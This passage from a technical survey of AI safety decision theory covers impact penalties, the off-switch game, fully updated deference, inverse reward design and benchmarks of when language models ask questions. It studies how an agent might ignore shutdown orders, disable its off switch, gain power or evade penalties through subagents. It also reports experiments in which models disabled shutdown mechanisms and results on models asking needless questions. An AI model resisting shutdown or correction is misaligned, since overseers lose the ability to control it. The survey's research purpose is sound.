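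where future value means what the agent could achieve once it knows the goal, averaged over the possible goals. This has the form of an impact penalty with λ = p/(1 − p), and it gives λ a meaning. Suppose an irreversible action gains 1 on average in every step until the correction, but reduces what the agent can achieve afterwards by 5. The action is worthwhile if p/(1 − p) is below 0.2, which means that *p* is below one in six. If the agent expects to wait more than six steps, it should act, and otherwise it should keep its options open.

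If no correction ever comes, *p* is zero and the penalty disappears. This agrees with the earlier result that uncertainty about objective weights is no reason for caution when the agent will learn nothing more. The agent should be careful because it will know more later, which is also why the town waits for the flood study.

Unlike AUP, this derivation counts gains in future value as a benefit, so an agent has a reason to increase its own power. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of situations, most possible goals are best served by keeping options open and staying switched on. Such an agent might prevent its own correction, but the derivation rules this out by assuming that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to remove the incentive to gain power, but the theory doesn't explain why the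 penalty should have the form it has. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing method as an exact solution to their problem.

The other difference is that the designer must say which goals are possible and how likely each is. Turner and colleagues suspect that existing penalties work reasonably well for many choices of goals and probabilities, and their test with a goal and its opposite supports this for two small grids. But they note that a formula for a cautious motive does not mean anyone knows how to train an AI to have that motive.

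### When a penalty equals planning for the worst

A penalty can also be an exact replacement for worst-case reasoning. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each point of reduction in blood pressure is worth the same and that the dose costs a²/20, so that the payoff is θa − a²/20. If θ could lie anywhere within 0.5 of 1, the worst case for a positive dose is 0.5, and the worst payoff is

a − 0.5|a| − a²/20

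This is the payoff for θ = 1 with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of action. The penalty weight is the largest possible error in θ. The best dose falls from 10 units to 5, while a doctor who maximizes the expected payoff would still give 10.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove a general equivalence between robust and regularized planning for agents that make many decisions. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Robust planning looks for the policy with the best value under the worst model in a given set. Regularized planning uses a single model but subtracts a penalty that depends on the policy. They give the same result if the penalty matches the set of models. The advantage of regularized planning is mainly speed, since the agent doesn't have to search for the worst model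 at every step. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to agents that learn without a model.

The simple formulas hold when the possible models form a ball around the agent's best model, with a radius that measures how wrong the best model could be. The set of possible models must also be rectangular, meaning the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. This assumption is pessimistic if the same mistake would affect every state in the same way.

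The right penalty also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. A penalty on the policy alone covers only uncertainty about rewards. To cover uncertainty about what its actions do, the agent needs a second penalty that depends on the value it expects from later states, because a mistake about where an action leads is worse when more is at stake there. A fixed penalty per unit of action therefore can't protect an agent as well in an operating theater, where mistakes can do more harm, as in a storeroom.

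The equivalence also doesn't imply that the penalty will pull the agent toward doing nothing. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 10 and 9, and the pair of true rewards may be anywhere within a Euclidean distance of 5 from the estimated pair. An agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed a reward of only 5. One that chooses by a fair coin is guaranteed an expected reward of about 5.96, because the errors can't be at their worst for both actions at once. Robustness therefore makes the agent randomize in this case. It leads to inaction only if the agent is surer about the result of doing nothing than about the alternatives, as the doctor is.

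### Setting the penalty weight

The designers in the experiments searched for a value of λ, which they could have calculated if it stood for a known quantity, such as the radius of a set of models or the chance of a correction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Nobody could use this method outside a test, because a designer who could write down those preferences would not need a penalty.

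Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task, which requires only the task reward. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. One could also start low and raise λ until the behavior is acceptable, but then the agent may do damage in every trial of a rejected value, and side effects that nobody notices will count as acceptable. Starting high is safer because in the early trials the agent fails by not acting. In the example with the robot and the vase, a designer who lowered λ from 10 would stop just below 4.5, where the robot first moves and goes around the vase.

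#### Adjusting caution while acting

The best λ may change while the agent is working. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust an agent's caution after every step according to what happened. Let *b* be the agent's boldness, ε the average loss that its designer will tolerate, and ℓ the loss at the latest step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is

new b = old b + η(ε − ℓ)

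where η sets the size of the adjustments. If ε is 0.1, a harmless step raises boldness by 0.1η and a step with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.9η, so nine harmless steps cancel one bad one. For an agent with an impact penalty, lowering *b* would mean raising λ.

Adding up the rule over t steps shows that the average loss is exactly

ε + (b₁ − bₜ₊₁)/(ηt)

where b₁ is the initial boldness. The average can therefore stay above ε only if boldness keeps falling. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe level of boldness, at or below which the agent's average loss over any K steps is at most ε. Boldness then can't fall much further than that level, and the average loss is at most

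ε + ((b₁ − b_safe)/η + K)/t

If ε and η are both 0.1, the starting point is 1 unit above the safe level, and K = 5, the limit is 0.2 after 150 steps and 0.11 after 1,500. The result doesn't require probabilities or a correct model, and it holds even if an opponent chooses what happens.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing an area busy with pedestrians, whose paths came from real video. The robot adjusted how much weight it put on staying away from people. It crossed faster than a robot using an existing method that draws safety regions around predicted positions. It avoided collisions when η was large enough, but with η close to zero it adapted too slowly and hit people. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same rule to several agents sharing a space.

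Unlike a fixed λ, this rule lets an agent become bolder as it does well. But it responds to losses that have already happened, so it can't make the agent more cautious before the first one. An agent that has caused no harm becomes bolder at every step, until harm occurs or greater boldness no longer changes what it does. This is reasonable when the loss is standing slightly too close to a pedestrian, but an acceptable average loss is not much use when the damage is irreversible. The rule also requires someone to measure the loss, and a side effect that nobody has thought of will not appear in ℓ. Impact penalties were designed to avoid this difficulty.

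### Objections to impact penalties

#### The baseline may be unsafe or absurd

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash. The stepwise penalty uses that crash as its baseline, so it doesn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for every task.

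Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not what is safe. If a default outcome is bad, the agent did not cause it and should not be penalized for it. This answers the objection that doing nothing can have bad results, but it does not solve the problem with the car, where the agent is the reason doing nothing is dangerous. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the choice of baseline was still "more of an art than a science".

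#### Undoing one's effects can be good or bad

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. But it also removes the reason to undo harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

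Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent has followed the baseline from the beginning. In that world the door stays shut and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But under this baseline, agents also put the rescued vase back. To treat the two vases differently, a penalty must distinguish the purpose of the task from its side effects, and a formula that measures only the distance between two states cannot do that.

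#### The agent could have something else do the work

AUP penalizes changes in what the agent itself can achieve. An agent could build a subagent that pursues the task without any penalty and does not help with the auxiliary goals. The first agent's own abilities would hardly change, so its penalty would be small even if the subagent became very powerful. Under the stepwise baseline, whatever the subagent does later also counts as part of what happens by default.

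One reply is to look further ahead when calculating the penalty. If the agent simulates what follows from building the subagent, it is penalized at that moment for any later damage that would reduce its own options. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted also helps, because the damage then continues to count against it. Neither reply covers a subagent that gains power while carefully leaving the first agent's options as they were. A designer could instead measure what anyone in the world can achieve, but would then need a model of everyone else. Looking ahead likewise works only as well as the agent can predict the subagent's behavior, so the penalty depends on the knowledge of effects that it was meant to replace.

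#### The agent may become too timid to be useful

A penalty for change also discourages good changes, and AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. In the 2019 gridworld experiments, the AUP agent never reached its goal when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty was λ, while the task reward was only 1. In SafeLife, AUP worked well with a final λ of 0.1 and became more conservative at 0.5. When Turner and colleagues raised λ further, the agent stopped moving.

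*SafeLife 1.0* suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect agents but not necessarily of agents that are still learning. In their tests of different settings, the default version of AUP earned 98% as much reward as PPO with just over half the side effects. They suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction, since the AUP agents also learned faster once the penalty was switched on. An agent that already knew the best way to do its task would not have this advantage, and would lose some reward whenever the penalty changed its behavior.

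## Uncertain objectives and deference to people

An impact penalty makes an agent hold back without consulting anyone. If someone who understands the objective better is available, the agent can instead defer to that person by letting them decide or asking before it acts. As in the example of the doctor's question about dizziness, asking can be worthwhile even when uncertainty about an objective weight doesn't by itself justify changing the action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why an AI agent might let people switch it off.

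### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know U. The person does know U, but cannot write down all their preferences in advance. The robot can

- act immediately, without giving the person a chance to intervene, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0; or
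- propose the action and wait for the person either to allow it or to switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting, E[U], and the value of switching off, so deferring is never worse than either. The gain over the better of the two is

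E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]

The robot's expected gain from deferring to the person is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U, the utility of its proposed action, could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, because the robot learns the sign of U from the person's decision.

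Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If μ is 1, acting is worth 1 however large σ is. Deferring is worth 1.08 if σ is 1 and 1.40 if σ is 2, because the person prevents the harmful cases, which have a probability of 16% and 31% respectively.

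Deferring to a person can sometimes lead a robot to do more. If μ is −1 and σ is 2, a robot that can't ask anyone should switch itself off. If it can ask a rational person, proposing the action has an expected value of 0.40, and the person allows it 31% of the time.

However, the person's decision must depend on U. If something unrelated, such as lightning, triggered the off switch, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U]. The robot could do at least as well by either acting immediately or switching itself off, so it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

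### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, whatever U is. Deferring gives max(U, 0) when the person is right and min(U, 0) when the person is wrong. Since these two always add up to U, the expected value of deferring is

(1 − 2q)·E[max(U, 0)] + q·E[U]

The table shows this value when the mean of U is 1, so that acting is always worth 1.

| Standard deviation of U | Person never wrong | Wrong 20% of the time | Wrong 25% of the time |
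|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.26 | 1.13 |

If the person is wrong 20% of the time, the robot should act when its standard deviation is 1 and defer when it is 2, with deferring becoming better at about 1.8. If the person is wrong 25% of the time, the robot should act in both cases, because deferring becomes better only at about 2.3. If the person is wrong half the time, deferring is never better, however uncertain the robot is.

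In this game, deferring is better than acting exactly when the robot would still want to stop after hearing an order to stop. At a standard deviation of 1 and an error rate of 20%, 57% of such orders are mistakes and the actions they prevent have an average value of 0.51, so the robot would do better to ignore them. At a standard deviation of 2, only 36% are mistakes and the prevented actions have an average value of −0.10, so the robot would do better to obey. Greater uncertainty therefore changes the robot's choice only because someone better informed is available. Without that person, acting is worth 1 in every row of the table.

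A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because it makes the person as likely to allow a disaster as to block a trivial benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar model, in which an irrational person always picks the worse option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that mistakes are more common when little is at stake. For a normally distributed U, they prove that the gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

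σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

where π is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the person's choice follows U more closely or when the robot is less certain of U.

For example, suppose the person judges U with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the robot's standard deviation is also 1, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.24, so deferring is worth 0.98, slightly less than acting. This person is wrong 18% of the time, but if the error rate were 18% for every value of U, deferring would be worth only 0.87. If the robot's standard deviation is 2, deferring to the original person is worth 1.32.

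Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear objective, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also don't think designers should make a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Robots that were too uncertain deferred more readily but were worse at choosing which action to propose, and this loss grew faster when they had more actions to choose from.

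### The four cases

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the game to include how the robot learns about the person. The person first reports preferences between some pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate how much the person values each option. The robot then considers replacing the current choice with a new one. In the paper's example, an online store's AI system could recommend having a customer return a product for inspection instead of issuing an immediate refund. A boundedly rational person sometimes picks the worse of two options, especially when the two are similar in value.

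| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if its expected value is at least that of acting or doing nothing |

The last case uses the calculation above for a person whose errors in judging values are normally distributed. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible person.

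The results in the left column hold even when the robot is wrong. A robot that treats a mistaken estimate as exact acts as if it knew the truth, so it won't defer to a fallible person who could correct it. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that represented their uncertainty with one of three approximate methods sometimes did, and the choice of method made little difference.

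Asking also takes people's time. If this causes any loss, a robot with no uncertainty should never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot should ask only if the expected gain exceeds the loss. With a rational person and a mean of 1, that gain is 0.08 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.40 at a standard deviation of 2, so if the loss is 0.1, the robot should act in the first case and ask in the second.

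People can also seem less rational than they are. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. A person who can't compare them, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate, may choose at random and give a different answer next time. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot would interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer. They therefore recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable.

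### Deference fades as the agent learns

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns. Suppose the person is wrong 20% of the time and the robot's estimate of U starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the robot defers. It then observes the person's behavior, which gives it an independent estimate of U, also with a standard deviation of 2. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard deviation to 1.41. If the mean is still 1, deferring is now worth only 0.92 and acting is worth 1, so the robot acts.

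Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. People might tell an uncertain AI that it should let them shut it down, because they know more about its true objective than it does. But the AI might do better by studying them until it knows everything relevant that they know, after which it would have no reason to obey.

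One reply is that a robot should defer less as it learns what people want. Once it has learned this correctly, it no longer needs their corrections, just as an experienced doctor consults a supervisor less often than a student does. New situations may also bring new uncertainty, so the robot may still need to ask.

But the reply assumes that the robot learns the right objective. People want an off switch partly in case it learns the wrong one, and a robot confident in the wrong objective has no more reason to defer than one confident in the right objective. The robot may not even need to leave people in control while it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were others, the robot might disable its off switch, learn about U in another way, and decide for itself whether to act.

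How much a robot's declining deference matters depends on whether the correct objective is among those it considers. If it is, and the robot learns reliably, the robot becomes more trustworthy as it defers less. If the correct objective is missing, more evidence can make the robot more certain of a wrong one.

### When the true objective is missing

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about colors, but no reason to reconsider making paperclips when people object.

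Overlooking one unlikely outcome can change whether a robot defers to a person. Suppose a robot is certain that its action is worth 2, and the person is wrong 20% of the time. Acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 1.6, so the robot acts. If it instead gives a 5% probability to the action being a disaster worth −20, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring is worth 1.32, so it defers. The robot would defer at any probability of disaster above about 2.4%.

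If the robot thinks a disaster has a 1% probability, it should ignore a first order to stop, since the order raises this probability to only 4%. A second, independent order raises it to 14%, and the robot should then obey. But if the robot never considered the possibility of a disaster, the probability it gives to one stays at zero, and it will interpret any number of orders to stop as mistakes.

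Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an ordinary programming error can remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown instructions. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward function while learning what it is. In Carey's examples, the programmer specifies the wrong form for the reward function.

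In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues studied robots that infer what a person wants from the person's orders. Such a robot won't follow even the first order unless that order is the best choice under some objective the robot considers possible. Suppose a cleaning robot assumes that people care only about speed and tidiness. It won't obey an order to stop vacuuming at night, because no weighting of those two goals accounts for a person's concern about noise. Milli and colleagues found that leaving out something people care about makes a robot less obedient than it should be, while including something irrelevant makes it more obedient. So if too little obedience is the greater danger, it is safer for a designer to include something that may not matter than to leave it out. They also examined how a robot could detect that something is missing.

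#### A useful exception or a fault

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a disagreement about whether a robot should ever ignore a shutdown command. Milli and colleagues considered this a useful feature, because a robot that understands what people want can do better than one that obeys every mistaken order. Carey considered it a fault. Ignoring mistaken orders is useful if the robot's model of people is accurate, but a robot with a wrong model may ignore a correct order because it concludes that the person is mistaken. A model of anything as complex as human preferences will almost certainly contain errors, and Milli and colleagues recognized this danger.

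*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. The proof assumes that the agent can work out the hidden information behind the person's decision, knows what else the person has observed, and can control whether it shuts down. It also assumes that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Real people and AI agents are unlikely to meet all four conditions.

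Carey recommended looking for guarantees that require less to be correct, for instance one small, verified part of the software instead of all the agent's beliefs and possible objectives. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task can outweigh them. The agent would then obey even when certain that the person was mistaken. They admit that such a rule would be hard for an AI to learn from people's preferences. They also cite experiments in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over a user's requests.

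### Do language models ask when they should?

An unknown preference matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose an AI agent is choosing an apartment for a group of friends and doesn't know whether they prefer a balcony or a second bathroom. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent doesn't need to ask.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,320 tasks to test whether language models recognize this. The tasks involve choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching pairs. Each task has a partner with the same kind of uncertainty, but the model needs to ask a question or relax a constraint in only one of the two. In the other, it should act.

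| Model | Wrong decisions when it should have acted | Wrong decisions when it should have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 of 2,160 (22%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

Both models were good at noticing that something was missing, but they often asked a question or proposed a change when they could already have acted. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of individual tasks but got both tasks right in only 86% of pairs.

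In a separate set of 540 pairs, Li, Lin and colleagues added to the instructions an exact description of what each kind of answer had to contain. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 77% to 98%. This suggests that the model asked unnecessary questions more because of the instructions than because it could not tell when a question was needed. The test used a strict standard, under which a model should act only if some action is acceptable in every possible case. An agent that weighed the drawbacks of asking might reasonably act when one action is very likely, but not certain, to be right.

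### Does an agent's uncertainty predict failure?

An AI agent that asks for help only when it is unsure needs to be unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this with five open-weight language models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered difficult research questions using up to 80 web searches and page visits, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

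The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Point in the run | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Halfway | about 0.60 |
| 90% complete | below 0.70 |
| Finished | 0.85 |

Four other measures, based on the probabilities the models gave to the words they generated, did no better at any stage. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but only because it would flag almost every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

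Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. In one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in an approach that the agent soon abandons does little to predict the final result. Coding agents changed direction less often, and for the three models tested, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest this is because coding agents change files as they work, so their early decisions constrain later ones.

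A research agent that has only read web pages can start again at the end if its confidence is low. In the experiments, this produced more accurate answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped, for a similar number of steps. Starting again won't restore a deleted database, so an agent that could delete one needs a useful warning before it acts. The coding results suggest that such warnings may be more informative in these settings, but still far from reliable.

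Other evidence also gives little reason to rely on stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

### When intervening helps

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to intervene should depend on whether changing what the agent does now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage. Even a perfect prediction of failure doesn't establish this. Suppose one run has a 90% chance of failing, and a person's help would reduce this to 88%. Another has a 40% chance of failing, and help would reduce it to 10%. If the person has time to help with only one, they should choose the second, although the first is much more likely to fail. The same logic applies in the off-switch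 game, where the robot defers based on how much it expects the person's decision to improve the result, not on how unsure it is.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured such differences directly. They stopped simulated agents at 1,036 decision points, copied the situation, and tried every permitted type of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The original agent continued after that step. They scored each result for success, the cost of the interaction and serious errors, meaning irreversible actions taken without the required permission. Always asking scored 0.165 below the best single type of action, while always making an irreversible change scored 0.210 below it.

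They then used these results to train a controller, a separate model that chose the type of action for the agent. One version overrode the agent at 93% of its decision points and lowered the score on the complete tasks by 0.071. Another version permanently returned control to the agent once it had proposed the same type of action three times in a row. It overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.034. Too much intervention therefore made performance worse, even though the controller had learned from the measured effects of each action.

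The evidence for the controller itself is weaker. The best action differed between repeated measurements at 345 of 725 decision points, so much of what it learned from was noise. Liu and colleagues also could not show that it outperformed a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. The agents were small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. Serious errors became more common in every test of the final controller for which Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers describe the higher scores as evidence of greater competence, not greater safety.

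## Pessimistic planning and deliberately added uncertainty

An overconfident agent asks for help too rarely and, in Brainard's problem, acts too strongly. Its designers could correct for this by making it assume more uncertainty than its data suggest, or plan for the worst case it still finds plausible. Either can help, but too much of either can do more harm than the overconfidence did.

### Too little and too much

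In the running example, the true standard deviation of θ is 0.5. Suppose the doctor believes it has a different value and chooses the dose that would be best if that value were correct.

| Standard deviation the doctor assumes | Dose | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 31.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 50.3 |

The true expected loss of a dose *a* is 20 + 1.25(a − 8)², so it grows as the dose moves away from 8 units in either direction. A doctor who starts by assuming an uncertainty of 0.1 does better by raising that assumption, up to 0.5. Above about 0.8, the doctor does worse than at 0.1.

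A correction that helps one agent can therefore make another much worse. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by five would give the overconfident doctor the correct value. A doctor who already assumed 0.5 would then assume 2.5, give 1.4 units and have an expected loss of 75. Designers need some evidence of how overconfident an agent is before they correct it.

Uncertainty about the true standard deviation is a reason to plan with a value above its average. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its average is 0.5, and the best dose for that value would be 8 units. But the expected loss depends on the variance, whose average is 0.41. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.64, so the best dose is 7.1 units.

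The extra uncertainty must also concern the right quantity, since more doubt about how fast a problem grows can make an agent act more.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated effect tends to overestimate that effect. Suppose a doctor tests ten drugs, each of which really lowers blood pressure by 1 point per unit, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the doctor picks the drug with the highest one, which averages 1.77. With a hundred drugs, it would average 2.25. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one because its effect was overestimated.

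Adding uncertainty around a mistaken mean can make a decision worse. The drug is weaker than the doctor's estimate of 1.77. If the doctor takes that estimate as exact, the dose is 5.7 units, which is too low, and the loss is 19. If the doctor also allows for the standard error, as Brainard's formula requires, the dose falls to 5.2 units and the loss rises to 23.

The proper correction moves each estimate toward the average of all options, and moves less reliable estimates further. If the options' true values have a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate has a standard error of s, the agent should keep a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the estimate's distance from the average.

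For example, suppose the true values of an agent's possible plans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates a familiar plan at 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and an unusual plan at 2 with a standard error of 2. After the correction, the familiar plan is worth 0.99 and the unusual one 0.4, so the agent chooses the familiar plan even without a preference for caution. If its figures for τ and s are right, the chosen plan will on average be worth what the agent expects. The curse is therefore a reason for extra pessimism only when the agent skips this correction or uses the wrong figures, which is likely when it considers plans unlike any it has tried.

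### Inferring the reward a designer meant

A designer's reward function is an estimate of what the designer wants. It may work well in the situations the designer had in mind and badly elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the reward function it receives, the proxy, as evidence about the true one.

In their example, a robot must reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer tests it only on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The method has two steps.

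In the first, the robot asks how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy if the true reward had weights *w*. It assumes that

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward, under w, of what the proxy makes a robot do in training)

where β is how good the robot thinks the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each *w*. Since the training maps contained no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behavior there, so the proxy provides no evidence about the weight on lava. The robot learns that it should trust the weights on dirt and grass but not the one on lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the possible true rewards need not be the same as the proxies the designer could have written.

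In the second step, the robot samples several sets of weights from these probabilities and chooses the path with the highest reward under the worst set. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes four steps, two of them over lava, and the detour takes eight. If the weight on a square of lava could be −5, 0 or 5, with equal probability, the direct path is worth 6 on average and the detour is worth 2. In the worst case, the direct path is worth −4 and the detour is still worth 2, so a pessimistic robot takes the detour.

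Both steps are necessary. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a robot that maximized its expected reward would use only the average weights.

#### The experiment

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for lava.

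A robot that took the proxy literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. With two sensors, the inverse reward design robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on, because rewards based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training. When a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, it sometimes labeled lava as a target, and both robots did worse.

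#### Where zero is

In worst-case planning, adding a constant to every option's reward under one set of weights can change which option has the best worst case, even though that set still favors the same option. Planning by expected value does not have this problem.

Suppose a robot can stay where it is or go ahead, and is unsure whether reward function A or B is correct. Going ahead yields 8 more reward than staying if A is correct, and 1 less if B is correct.

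| Where zero is | Staying, under A and B | Going, under A and B | Choice by the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 and 0 | 8 and −1 | Stay |
| Going is worth 0 | −8 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Go |

The preferences are identical in both rows. With two options, a pessimistic robot picks the one its designer assigned zero reward unless the other is better under every reward function it considers. Pessimism about rewards therefore favors a baseline that the designer has to choose. This problem is similar to finding a common unit for uncertain objective weights.

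Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines for valuing a path. If the starting state is worth zero, a very uncertain robot tries to stay put. If the average conditions from training are worth zero, it looks for a path like those it would have taken in training. The third baseline compares each path with the other paths available. The training baseline worked best, which they attribute to the test maps resembling the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

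They also acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would keep away from an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest it should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The method can't work well unless the robot considers a reward close to the true one.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be pessimistic about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

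The agent has a list of world models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. At every step it

- updates the probability of each model;
- takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability;
- finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these models; and
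- samples one world model and one model of the mentor, and asks the mentor to act if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world, or if its own worst case is a reward of zero.

An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic". Suppose the doctor assigns 48% probability to θ = 0.5, 48% to θ = 1.5 and 4% to θ = −0.2. At β = 0.95, the first two models cover the required probability, and the dose is 10 units. At β = 0.97, the doctor must include the third model, and the dose drops to zero, as in the earlier minimax examples. A small rise in pessimism can stop the agent from acting, so it is important that the agent has somebody to ask.

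#### What the agent guarantees

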